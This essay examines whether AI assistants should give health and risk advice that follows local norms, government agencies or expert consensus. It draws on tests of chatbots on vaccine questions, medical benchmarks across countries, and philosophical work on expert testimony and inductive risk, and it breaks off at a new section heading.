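Assistants from private companies also rely on American agencies. In October 2026 a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about measles vaccination. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine, cited the CDC's advice to give two doses, and said that the best evidence shows no link with autism. ChatGPT therefore used the CDC's advice on doses but did not adopt the agency's new position on autism.

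The testers then asked for help refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor in support of that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on each concern. It did find a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children. But when they asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, it said it would separate real side effects from retracted findings and then listed no papers. That failure matters because MMR does have rare side effects, such as seizures caused by fever, and a sceptical parent who gets no answer may assume that the assistant is hiding something.

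The team also asked for ways to persuade a reluctant relative. One of ChatGPT's suggestions was to imagine which you would regret more, a sore arm after the vaccine or a serious illness without it. The conclusion is right, but it is unfair to compare the usual result of vaccinating with a rare result of not vaccinating. A sceptic could equally compare a rare result of vaccinating with the usual result of not vaccinating. The test was informal, covered one product and did not measure how much its answers vary.

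More systematic studies have mostly found accurate answers, though in older models. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, Laily (2026) put questions based partly on conspiracy theories to four chatbots in February 2025. All four gave neutral or favourable answers about the HPV vaccine and invented no facts, but they wrote well above the reading level recommended for the general public. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek answered 93 per cent of vaccine questions correctly in Polish.

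The largest test is *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, with 1,886 multiple-choice questions on 14 vaccines. The 13 models tested, none newer than the GPT-4.5 generation, answered 86 per cent correctly in English, 84 per cent in Spanish and 80 per cent in Chinese. Most questions differed between languages, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed little difference between languages when given the same 100 questions in each.

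The type of question mattered at least as much. The models correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about common myths, but 82.5 per cent of those about doses and recommendations. In a sample of 150 wrong answers, about half were too general, and many of the others got a rule about intervals, ages or medical exceptions wrong. This fits the distinction between facts and local conditions, because the answer to a myth is the same everywhere and appears in thousands of documents, while the right number of doses depends on the country and the year.

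That also makes such questions hard to mark. In one of the study's examples of an error, a model recommended two doses instead of three for people aged 15 and over. Three doses is the traditional American rule for the HPV vaccine at that age, but since 2022 the WHO has accepted one or two doses up to the age of 20. If the question was about HPV, whether the model's answer was right could depend on the country.

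Accurate answers don't necessarily lead to more vaccination. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, ran a randomised trial with parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the HPV vaccine. Some parents talked to a chatbot and some read government web pages, both for at least three minutes, and the rest did neither. Straight afterwards, the pages raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no intervention, and two versions of the chatbot raised it by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days only the pages still had an effect, and no group reported having vaccinated more children.

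Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) points out that the trial may overstate how well the written materials work, since some hesitant parents might not spend three minutes reading them. A chatbot did better in an earlier Chinese trial. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that within two weeks, 7.1 per cent of parents with access to the chatbot had vaccinated their daughters or made an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others. But the others received no extra information, so the trial can't show whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

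The American result also depended on the government pages being accurate. Thomas Bollyky, a global health specialist quoted in CFR's *Vaccine Skepticism Has Risen in the U.S. and in Many Other Countries*, expects misinformation in official American sources to spread to other countries. Assistants could help spread it. For example, a developer who listed the CDC as a trusted source before November 2025 may now be passing the agency's claim about autism to users in Nairobi.

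### One parent's question

A mother in Ohio asks whether to delay her one-year-old's MMR vaccine, which is now due. She has read on the CDC's website that nobody has ruled out a link with autism, and she has heard that the president wants the vaccine split into separate injections.

An assistant that follows expert consensus would tell her not to wait. It would explain that large studies have found no link, that the separate vaccines aren't on sale, and that her child could catch measles in the meantime. It should also describe the real side effects and ask whether the child has a condition, such as a weakened immune system, that makes the vaccine unsuitable. Why this consensus deserves more trust than the agency's page depends on the larger question of how to choose between experts.

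An assistant that follows local norms would first have to decide which authority to follow. The president's order is to separate the injections, while her paediatrician very probably recommends giving the combined one now. Choosing the federal government as the highest authority would mean passing on a false claim about autism and advising her to wait for a product she can't buy. If the assistant chose the doctors because they have better evidence, it would be following expert consensus rather than local norms.

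The best argument for deferring to a government anyway is that a foreign company shouldn't overrule a country's health ministry. Ministries know about local outbreaks and shortages, and people can vote against the politicians who run them. Parents may also lose trust in both their doctor and the assistant if the two give different advice. These are good reasons to follow the ministry on when to give a dose or which approved brand to use, but weak reasons to repeat a false statement about what vaccines do, because being elected doesn't give a government special knowledge of medical questions such as what causes autism.

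An assistant that presented both sides would treat the Danish studies and the CDC's sentence as comparable evidence. One that declined to answer would leave her with only the web page that worried her. Giving her the facts without a verdict would work much better, because she would learn how small any undetected effect must be and what measles does to children. She would probably reach the same conclusion as the experts, but she would have to do more of the reasoning herself.

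Whichever policy it follows, the assistant should report the official advice accurately. A user in Ohio may need to know what the CDC recommends, what the state's schools require and what her insurance covers. These are facts about her local conditions even if the advice behind them is bad. The assistant can tell her what the CDC claims on its page and explain that the research contradicts it.

She might accept all of this and still prefer to wait, because she would blame herself more for a side effect than for a disease. That choice is partly a matter of her own values and attitude to risk, but it also affects other families. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others, so about 14 in 15 people, or 93 per cent, must be immune to stop an outbreak from growing. Babies too young for the vaccine depend on everyone else to reach that level. An assistant can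 tell her this and still respect her right to decide.

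## Should an assistant follow local norms?

An assistant that followed federal advice would have failed the mother in Ohio, but one that ignored where its users live would fail many more people, because good advice in one country can be useless or harmful in another. Supporters of following local norms argue that conditions differ from place to place, that people depend on local institutions, that communities have a right to decide for themselves, and that imposing one foreign standard on everybody is dangerous. A developer could accept some of these arguments and reject others.

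### Local conditions

*AfriMed-QA* (2024), a collection of medical exam questions from African countries, gives several reasons why the right answer can depend on the place. Some communities have to vaccinate children earlier or later than usual because clinics are hard to reach. A skin disease looks different on dark skin. Cancer patients often see a doctor much later than patients in Western countries, and the hospital may lack the drugs or equipment that Western textbook treatments require.

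Differences in local conditions are, by themselves, a reason to know local facts, which an assistant that follows expert consensus also needs. Such an assistant would recommend the hepatitis B vaccine at birth more strongly where more mothers carry the virus, whatever people there think of vaccines. Local conditions are a reason to follow local norms only when the assistant doesn't know what those conditions are. The doctors who write a national guideline usually know which infections circulate and which drugs the pharmacies stock. An assistant that knows only which country the user is in may therefore give better advice by passing on that guideline than by reasoning from general medical knowledge.

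### Local institutions

Advice also has to fit the institutions that will carry it out. American guidelines recommend that people at average risk start screening for bowel cancer at 45, but the English health service sends people their first test kit at 50. A 46-year-old in Leeds who followed the American advice would probably have to pay for a test.

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) shows how easily a test of medical AI can overlook local conditions. The study examined Myna Bolo, a chatbot that advises women in an underserved part of Mumbai on sexual and reproductive health, using 330 questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with doctors from many countries. The chatbot answered 244, and the automatic grader gave those answers consistently low scores. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot recommended low-mercury Indian fish such as rohu and katla, but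 it was graded against a list from the American market. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it explained that government hospitals fit them free of charge, and it lost marks for not mentioning American insurance.

Some of the lost marks were fairer than others. The question about breastfeeding in public named no country, so it was reasonable to require the answer to mention that laws vary. HealthBench also required a warning about high-mercury fish such as shark and marlin, which Indian boats catch too. And when a woman wrote that she had given birth two weeks earlier and cried every day, the chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation as well as a doctor. Dey and colleagues object that the grader required the names of antidepressants that Indian pharmacies don't sell without a prescription. But postnatal depression is dangerous in any country, and tea doesn't treat it.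 Two of the paper's authors decided which low marks were unfair, and other authors work for the charity that runs the chatbot. Still, the fish and the prices are clear cases, and training an assistant to score well on such a test would push it towards American answers.

Assistants already have trouble fitting their advice to a country. *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke et al., 2025) put 54 cases about bowel cancer screening to ChatGPT-4.5 from Canada, Italy, Romania and Britain. Its advice fully matched national guidelines or local surgeons' practice in 41 per cent of cases in Romania, 50 per cent in Canada, 56 per cent in Britain and 63 per cent in Italy. Most of the other answers were partly right. Romania had no wrong answers and Britain had seven. Asking in Italian or Romanian instead of English made almost no difference. The researchers didn't check each answer against the other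 countries' guidelines, so they couldn't tell advice meant for the wrong country from an ordinary medical mistake.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases, built from points on which the American and international editions of a medical reference work disagree. The models gave the right advice in about 69 per cent of the American cases and 58 per cent of the international ones. Some answers applied American criteria even though they used British vocabulary, such as "999" for an ambulance. Giving the models the right edition raised the international score to 77 per cent and halved the gap, while giving them the wrong edition lowered both scores.

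An assistant does better if it looks up the local guideline instead of relying on memory. Looking it up would also help users see whose advice they are getting. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* that eight models released by August 2025 recognised 71 to 90 per cent of the official recommendations in medical conversations. But even the best, GPT-5, could name the guideline behind only 30 per cent.

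### Self-determination and imposition

Both United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 begin by declaring that all peoples have a right to self-determination. Applied to risk, this means that the people who will live beside a hazard and pay for protection against it should decide whether to accept it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers further support in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which argues that goods such as security and medical care get their meaning from the society that distributes them, and that an outsider who overrides those meanings treats its members unjustly. On this view, France and Germany can both be right about nuclear reactors, and an American company has no standing to correct either.

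Self-determination is a stronger reason to respect a country's public decisions than to make an assistant's advice follow them. A parliament that closes reactors has decided what the country will build, not what its citizens may hear about reactors. People also need to hear the case against a policy before they can choose it freely, so an assistant that only repeated current policy would make self-determination harder.

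Only a few companies build assistants, and most are in the United States and China. The complaint about imposition is that if each gives all its users the same risk stance, these companies will influence how hundreds of millions of people weigh danger without having asked them. *TreeProbe* (2026), which tests what models know about Tibetan medicine, describes how models that know little about it fall back on Western medicine or traditional Chinese medicine. It argues that AI could in this way help dominant medical systems replace vulnerable ones.

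In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar default in Africa. They collected more than 100 herbal remedies that, according to published research, work about as well as a standard Western drug for the same complaint. When three small medical models completed sentences about African patients without further guidance, they gave the drug a higher probability than the herb in roughly 73 to 80 per cent of cases.

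But in a multiple-choice test from the same study that gave no information about the patient, five models had no common preference, and one chose herbs 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers described an African patient and asked for a traditional remedy, the models chose herbs, but often the wrong ones. BioMistral picked the right herb in 49.5 per cent of cases and the wrong one in 48.7 per cent. A model that has learned that Ugandans use herbs, but not which herb treats which illness, could do more harm than one that recommends the drug.

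Nimo and colleagues' example of a well-adapted answer mentions bitter leaf, a common Nigerian remedy, to someone asking about malaria. This is useful if the assistant adds that malaria can kill within days and needs proper drugs. The patient may already be taking bitter leaf, which is a reason to discuss it but not to recommend it as a cure.

### A definition of "locally appropriate"

Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, propose building location into the definition of a well-behaved AI system. They call a system geo-aligned if, for every question *q* and every place and time *g*, the mix of answers it gives (S) is close to the mix that would be appropriate there (L):

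D(L(· | q, g), S(· | q, g)) < ε

D measures how different the two mixes are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, you divide its share in L by its share in S, take the logarithm, and multiply by the share in L. The divergence is the sum of these results, which is 0 when the mixes are identical.

One example is the question "Can I buy pseudoephedrine over the counter?" Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that is sold freely in some countries and restricted or banned in others, and it can cause athletes to fail a drugs test. Suppose the appropriate mix of answers for the United States is 80 per cent "yes, with identification", 15 per cent "you need a prescription" and 5 per cent "be careful about doping". A system that gives the first answer 99.8 per cent of the time and each of the others 0.1 per cent of the time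 scores 0.77. One that divides its answers 70, 20 and 10 per cent scores 0.03, which is much better because a lower score means closer alignment.

Janowicz and colleagues hope that models could fill gaps in the data by learning from nearby places, which tend to have similar laws and customs. This may work for wedding dresses, another of their examples, but it would work badly for nuclear power, because Germany and France are neighbors and disagree about it.

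More seriously, the definition doesn't settle who decides what is appropriate. Janowicz and colleagues treat norms as belonging to a region's population, not to individuals. If L came from opinion polls, an assistant in Italy would have to tell most people who asked that genetically modified food is unsafe. An assistant that never said so would have an infinite divergence, because the formula would divide by zero. If L came from food regulators, that second assistant would score well. Janowicz and colleagues exempt some factual questions, such as the speed of light, from local variation, but the assistant would then have to recognise which questions about hazards are also exempt.

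### What professionals prefer

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States about whether AI systems should adapt their medical answers to the language of the question. The respondents were 170 medical professionals, 121 specialists in language technology and 57 anthropologists. The survey explained that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, and offered two opinions. The first was that language should make no difference, because the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to that culture's medical practices.

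The researchers also gave the question to 11 open models, with persona prompts for each profession and country.

| Group | People who preferred consistent answers | Models playing that group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 54% | 84% |
| Language-technology specialists | 61% | 80% |
| Anthropologists | 19% | 16% |

Anthropologists favoured adaptation in all three countries, by at least three to one. Medical professionals were divided, with 65 per cent preferring consistency in Germany, 53 per cent in Spain and 43 per cent in the United States. The difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that American medical staff are more used to thinking about cultural differences. In support, they found that culture features most often in American medical papers, followed by Spanish and then German ones. But with only three countries,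 the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The models overstated the support for consistency among medical and technical staff, and their answers hardly varied by country. German prompts made them less likely to favour consistency, though German medical staff favoured it most. When asked 20 times in each language without a persona, one model, Aya Expanse, chose adaptation every time in English and German and consistency every time in Spanish. Developers therefore can't rely on these models to learn what professionals in a country think and will have to ask the professionals themselves.

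The forced choice makes the human answers hard to interpret too. A respondent who thinks a patient in Mexico should get Mexican guidance, whatever language they write in, doesn't fully agree with either opinion. Respondents could write their own answer instead, but the researchers assigned these answers to one of the two opinions where they could and excluded the rest. The first opinion also sounds more attractive because it is worded as the scientific one. Respondents added 44 substantive comments. The most common request, made in 13 of them, was for the same medical content with its delivery adapted to the reader. Eight comments included the objection that language isn't culture, and seven expressed the fear that adaptation would lead to harmful bias. The national groups of medical staff were also small, with about 55 people in each, so the margin of error is around 13 percentage points.

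Even "the current state of scientific knowledge" doesn't always produce one answer. Bui and colleagues describe how American osteoporosis guidelines estimate fracture risk from bone density and about ten other variables, while those in German-speaking countries use about fifty, although doctors in both places can read the same research. An assistant that aims for consistency must still choose a guideline. Whether patients make better decisions with consistent or locally adapted answers matters more than what professionals prefer, but nobody has tested this yet.

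### Whose norm is it?

Before an assistant can follow a local norm, it has to find out which one applies. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Asking where the user lives would keep the assistant's answers from varying accidentally with the language of the question. But it wouldn't reveal the user's culture, since most of the variation in what people fear is within countries.

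Guessing a user's culture can make an assistant's answers worse. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that checklists of cultural data reduce cultures to static stereotypes. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) added details such as a Ramadan fast to medical exam questions. The models became less accurate, although a clinician confirmed that the right answers had not changed.

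Even a correctly identified norm is usually the majority's. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) cites a finding that 97.1 per cent of datasets for cultural alignment concentrate on majority views and discard those of minorities. An assistant that followed China's national norm might recommend Chinese medicine to Tibetans. The imposition that *TreeProbe* describes would then come from inside the country.

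Individual dissenters have a similar problem. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models reason when someone's preference conflicts with a custom. The models mostly let people depart from the custom when little was at stake or everyone involved shared the preference. They held to it more when the situation concerned respect, hospitality, family obligation or ritual. These cases are illustrative and don't concern hazards, but if the pattern carried over, models would give the least support to people when they most needed it, such as a woman who wanted a vaccine her family opposed.

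Governments can also create the norms that an assistant follows. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets local adaptation change only the lowest level of its rules, the guidelines, but makes an exception for compliance with the law, which governments control. China, for example, has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes caused by local laws. That would at least tell users why an answer differs, but a government that can dictate an answer may also be able to forbid the explanation. America.gov goes further than a legal exception, with a rule to use only official sources.

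An assistant that repeats a false local belief makes that belief harder to correct. People who hear it from a source that seems independent have less reason to doubt it, and what they write may end up in the training data for later models.

From about 2000, South African President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, partly as a challenge to Western assumptions about Africa. His government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs, and his health minister recommended garlic, lemon and beetroot. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay. Many South Africans disagreed with the government, and in 2002 a local campaign group won a Constitutional Court case that forced the government to provide a drug protecting babies from infection at birth. An assistant that took its norms from the government would have sided against those campaigners.

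### Respect and truth

Mbeki had a point about Western prejudice, and South Africans were entitled to decide how much to spend on drugs and which foreign companies to trust. But nothing they decided or believed could change what HIV did to people who caught it. A right to self-determination covers a community's choices, which can go badly wrong if the community is mistaken about the facts. Telling people that a belief is false can therefore be a way of respecting their right to decide.

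A relativist would reply that this assumes one culture's standards of evidence, those of Western science. The American philosopher Richard Rorty defended a view of this kind in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He argued that no neutral standard showed Cardinal Bellarmine to be unscientific when he cited scripture against Galileo's astronomy, because people settled what counts as science only later. Whatever its merits for astronomy, the argument is less convincing for medicine. Parents who trust a healer and parents who trust a hospital both want their child to live, so evidence about which children survive matters to both.

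The relativist's best reply is more modest. The American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Communities can reasonably differ about how much evidence they need. A Mexican village that could lose its native maize may demand more than an Iowa farmer would before calling a genetically modified crop safe. Communities can also differ over what counts as harm. A study that counts only deaths and crop yields would miss most of what the village stands to lose.

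This reply shows that a community can help decide which harms researchers measure and when to call something "safe", but it doesn't show that the probability of a particular harm depends on who is asking. An assistant could tell the villagers and the farmer how likely pollen is to carry the new gene into a neighbouring field of a given kind, and both could accept the figure even if only one of them called the crop safe.

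Relativism doesn't oblige a company to follow local norms. In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams criticised people who argue that "right" only means "right for a given society" and conclude that nobody should interfere with another society's values. That conclusion is meant to apply to every society, which the premise rules out. A consistent relativist in California could follow Californian norms in Nairobi. Supporters of local norms would do better to appeal to self-determination, a principle meant to apply everywhere.

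Self-determination applies most clearly to risk evaluation. It gives a society authority over what it builds, sells and requires, and an assistant should report those decisions accurately. They are also a sensible starting point for advising a user who hasn't stated their own values, but much less so for one who has. Local conditions and institutions give an assistant good reason to use local guidelines, as long as it treats them as evidence that could be wrong. None of the arguments shows that a person should adopt the average risk attitude of their compatriots, or that a community's opinion should change a risk estimate, although the community can say which harms the estimate should include.

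## Should it follow expert consensus?

A community's opinion can't make a harm more or less likely, so an assistant needs another source for its risk estimates, and the obvious one is the people who study the hazard. The mother in Ohio can't follow hundreds of thousands of children for years to see which develop autism, and she would need long training to judge a study that did. Trained researchers make mistakes, but probably fewer than she would on a question like hers.

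Some philosophers have called this kind of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that even someone who doesn't know an expert's reasons can have evidence that the expert has good ones. If you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic, you can reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You don't need any special knowledge of cars to discover this about the speaker.

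Mizrahi objects in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices and share most of their biases. There is good evidence for this in some fields. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-range forecasts were barely better than chance. But researchers estimate a vaccine's side effects by counting what happened to a great many people, and others can repeat the count. Deferring to experts is safer for such estimates than for forecasts, such as the early projections of what France's new reactors would cost.

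### Choosing between experts

The mother in Ohio has a harder problem, because the CDC's web page and her paediatrician disagree. Goldman suggests five things a layperson like her can check: the rival experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what other experts think of their competence.

Outsiders have difficulty judging arguments because most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that a non-expert can't tell whether they are true. But an outsider can notice when one side answers its opponents' points and the other does not. If the defenders of the CDC's page have no reply to the calculation of how large an effect on autism could go undetected in the Danish data, that counts against them, even for a reader who can't follow the statistics.

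Formal qualifications show what other experts thought of someone's competence. The CDC would normally do very well by that test, but its specialists had no part in the new page, so their qualifications are no reason to trust it.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight per cent of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies sponsor analyses of their more promising drugs. Both sides of the autism dispute have interests. Vaccine makers profit from vaccination, and a health secretary who has criticised vaccines for years has a reputation to defend. A bias shared by a whole profession is harder to detect, because the other experts you consult have it too.

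A track record may be the best evidence. Anyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess today, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Critics of vaccines used to blame autism on thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. Manufacturers had removed it from nearly all routine American childhood vaccines by 2001. If the critics had been right, autism diagnoses should have fallen among children born afterwards, but they kept rising.

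An assistant could go through all this for the mother in a minute, and it can also read the studies. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to settle a conflict between experts. You can judge the issue yourself, or judge the people who testify about it. Goldman recommends the second for laypeople because they lack the training for the first. A current assistant has much more of the necessary knowledge than they do. It can recalculate a margin of error or notice that two papers used the same children.

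However, the mother still has to trust a source she can't check, which is now the assistant. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Assistants nearly always answer this way, even when they are wrong. When an assistant agrees with the experts, its opinion isn't fully independent, because it learned medicine largely from what they wrote. If it wrongly overrules them, it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks.

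When an assistant's reading of the evidence differs from the expert consensus, it should report the consensus first and then explain its doubts. In the Philippines in 2016, it could have given parents both the WHO's position on the dengue vaccine and a few specialists' warnings. The parents could then have asked a doctor whether a blood test would help.

### When agreement is good evidence

The number of experts who agree matters only if they have not copied one another. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a health agency endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If the agency endorses this claim, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1. If two more equally reliable agencies reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If they copied the first agency, the odds stay at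 4 to 1.

Goldman states the condition exactly. Once agency A has endorsed a claim, agency B's endorsement adds evidence only if

P(B endorses, given that A does and the claim is true) > P(B endorses, given that A does and the claim is false)

If B is as likely to follow A when A is wrong as when A is right, B's agreement adds no evidence, even if B follows A only 40 per cent of the time. To add evidence, B doesn't need to repeat all of A's work. It could read A's reasoning, look for flaws A missed, and agree only if it finds none.

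By this test, official agreement is often weaker than it looks. About 20 countries had licensed the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia by November 2017, but their regulators relied on the same manufacturer's trials, which had not recorded whether most participants had already had dengue, so the approvals were not 20 separate checks for the danger that Sanofi then announced. The American scientists who called GM food safe in Pew's survey and the researchers who signed the statement denying a consensus should not count as hundreds of separate findings either, because many of them never studied the question themselves. An assistant can make the same mistake by treating a thousand web pages that repeat one press release as a thousand sources.

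Expert agreement is also weak evidence where experts can't safely disagree. In 1948 the Soviet Union's agricultural academy endorsed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics, and geneticists who objected lost their posts. After that, Soviet biologists' public agreement was almost worthless as evidence about heredity. The CDC's change of position has a related weakness as evidence, because it followed an order from the health secretary and not a new finding.

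Agreement among experts from different countries is most convincing when their governments want different answers. American officials have long promoted GM crops, while many European governments have tried to keep farmers from growing them. Yet scientific advisers on both sides have concluded that approved GM food is safe to eat, which would be surprising if they were only giving the answer their governments preferred. Where national academies disagree, as they did over the linear no-threshold model of radiation, there is no consensus to follow, and the assistant should give a range of estimates.

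### How much evidence is enough?

Experts, like communities, have to decide how much evidence is enough before they call something safe. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that we need to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, so he concluded that value judgments are part of their job too. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

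Suppose that tests leave a 3 per cent chance that a shipment of rice contains enough of a toxin to make people ill. Let H be the harm done by accepting toxic rice, W the loss from rejecting good rice, and p the probability that the rice is toxic. Accepting the shipment is better on average if

p × H < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p < W ÷ (W + H)

In a country with plenty of food, rejecting good rice does little harm. If W is 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent, so inspectors should reject the shipment. In a country with a food shortage, W might be 11. The threshold is then 11 ÷ 110, or 10 per cent, so inspectors should accept the shipment. The countries would disagree about whether the rice is safe, though their scientists agree on the 3 per cent. If an assistant treated one country's verdict as the scientific answer, it would also be applying in other countries that country's judgment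 about how bad it is to waste food.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that values are also needed earlier, when researchers choose methods, classify data and interpret results. One of her examples is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on several occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some growths were hard to classify. Regulators are more likely to restrict a harmless exposure if every doubtful growth is counted, and more likely to permit a dangerous one if none are. More careful examination can't always remove the doubt, so someone has to decide which mistake would be worse.

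Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if so, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but only report how probable they are. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A general scientific law has so many uses that no single threshold of evidence could suit them all.

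That also describes an assistant's position well, because an assistant gives the same finding to people who will use it in different ways. It could tell both countries that the chance of toxic rice is 3 per cent and let each apply its own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent, and so has still made a value judgment. This isn't very convincing, since you can be 3 per cent confident of something without first accepting a theory about your own confidence. Douglas's examples are a more serious problem for Jeffrey, because the pathologists' choices influence the probability before anyone reports it. An assistant can reduce the problem by showing how the result changes under different reasonable choices, as with the estimates of deaths from Chernobyl.

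Putting risks into words creates a further difficulty. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. In European medicine leaflets, for instance, a "rare" side effect occurs in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and a "very rare" one in fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the evidence fits anything from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 15,000, the writer has to choose between the more worrying "rare" and the more reassuring "very rare". An assistant can give the range instead, but many users will still ask whether the medicine is safe.

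Inductive risk matters most when the evidence is close to a threshold. If the chance of toxic rice were one in a million, both countries would accept the shipment. The argument does little to help the claim that vaccines cause autism, because the evidence against a link would satisfy almost any reasonable threshold. For borderline cases, Rudner advised being precise about which value judgments an inquiry contains. An assistant could follow this advice by explaining that an agency calls something unsafe because it acts on a 1 per cent chance of harm.

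### Are the public's fears mistakes?

If experts' verdicts contain value judgments, the public may have good reasons to reject some of them. Slovic, quoted by Covitt and Anderson, thought that lay people's idea of risk reflects "legitimate concerns that are typically omitted from expert risk assessments". Shrader-Frechette went further in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that when the evidence is uncertain, it is usually better to risk a false alarm than to miss a real danger, because a false alarm mainly costs the industry, while a missed danger harms people who never agreed to it. Her argument is more persuasive for a chemical plant than for the rice shipment, where a false alarm would leave people hungry.

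Cass Sunstein argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005) that much public fear is mistaken. People overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and strong emotions make them neglect probability. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein therefore wanted experts who weigh costs and benefits to have more influence over regulation.

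Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's fears often express their view of a good society. Someone who opposes nuclear power may be objecting to large, remote institutions. A regulator who dismisses that fear as a miscalculation is taking a side in a political argument without admitting it. Sunstein replied that values can't excuse factual mistakes. If people ban a technology because they wrongly believe it kills thousands, the ban may fail by their own standards.

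The two sides are partly discussing different things. Kahan and colleagues are most convincing about how to evaluate risks, and Sunstein about how to estimate them. They conflict over factual beliefs that people hold because of their values, since correcting the belief can feel like an attack on the value. A regulator may have to decide whether to act on such a belief, but an assistant can correct a wrong figure for deaths from nuclear power and still discuss who should control the electricity supply. The assistant should also remember that experts' values influence what they believe.

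Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, measured how experts and the public differ over AI. They asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or deciding legal cases. Each person rated 15 of them. These are the averages on a scale from −100 to +100:

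| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and they also gave risk less weight. The researchers estimated how strongly each rating influenced a person's overall verdict. Ten extra points of risk were offset by about five extra points of benefit for the public, but only about three for the experts. So even if the two groups agreed on how risky and useful a development was, they could still disagree about whether to welcome it. An assistant that adopted the experts' verdict would also adopt their weighting, and expertise in AI research doesn't make that weighting right.

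Some of the gap in perceived risk has a simpler explanation. The question was about risk to the respondent personally, and an AI researcher may really have less to fear from automation than an office clerk does. The experts also make their living from AI, so they do poorly on Goldman's test of interests. They were mostly volunteers from the researchers' networks and mailing lists, so they may not represent the field.

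### Does it help to tell people what experts think?

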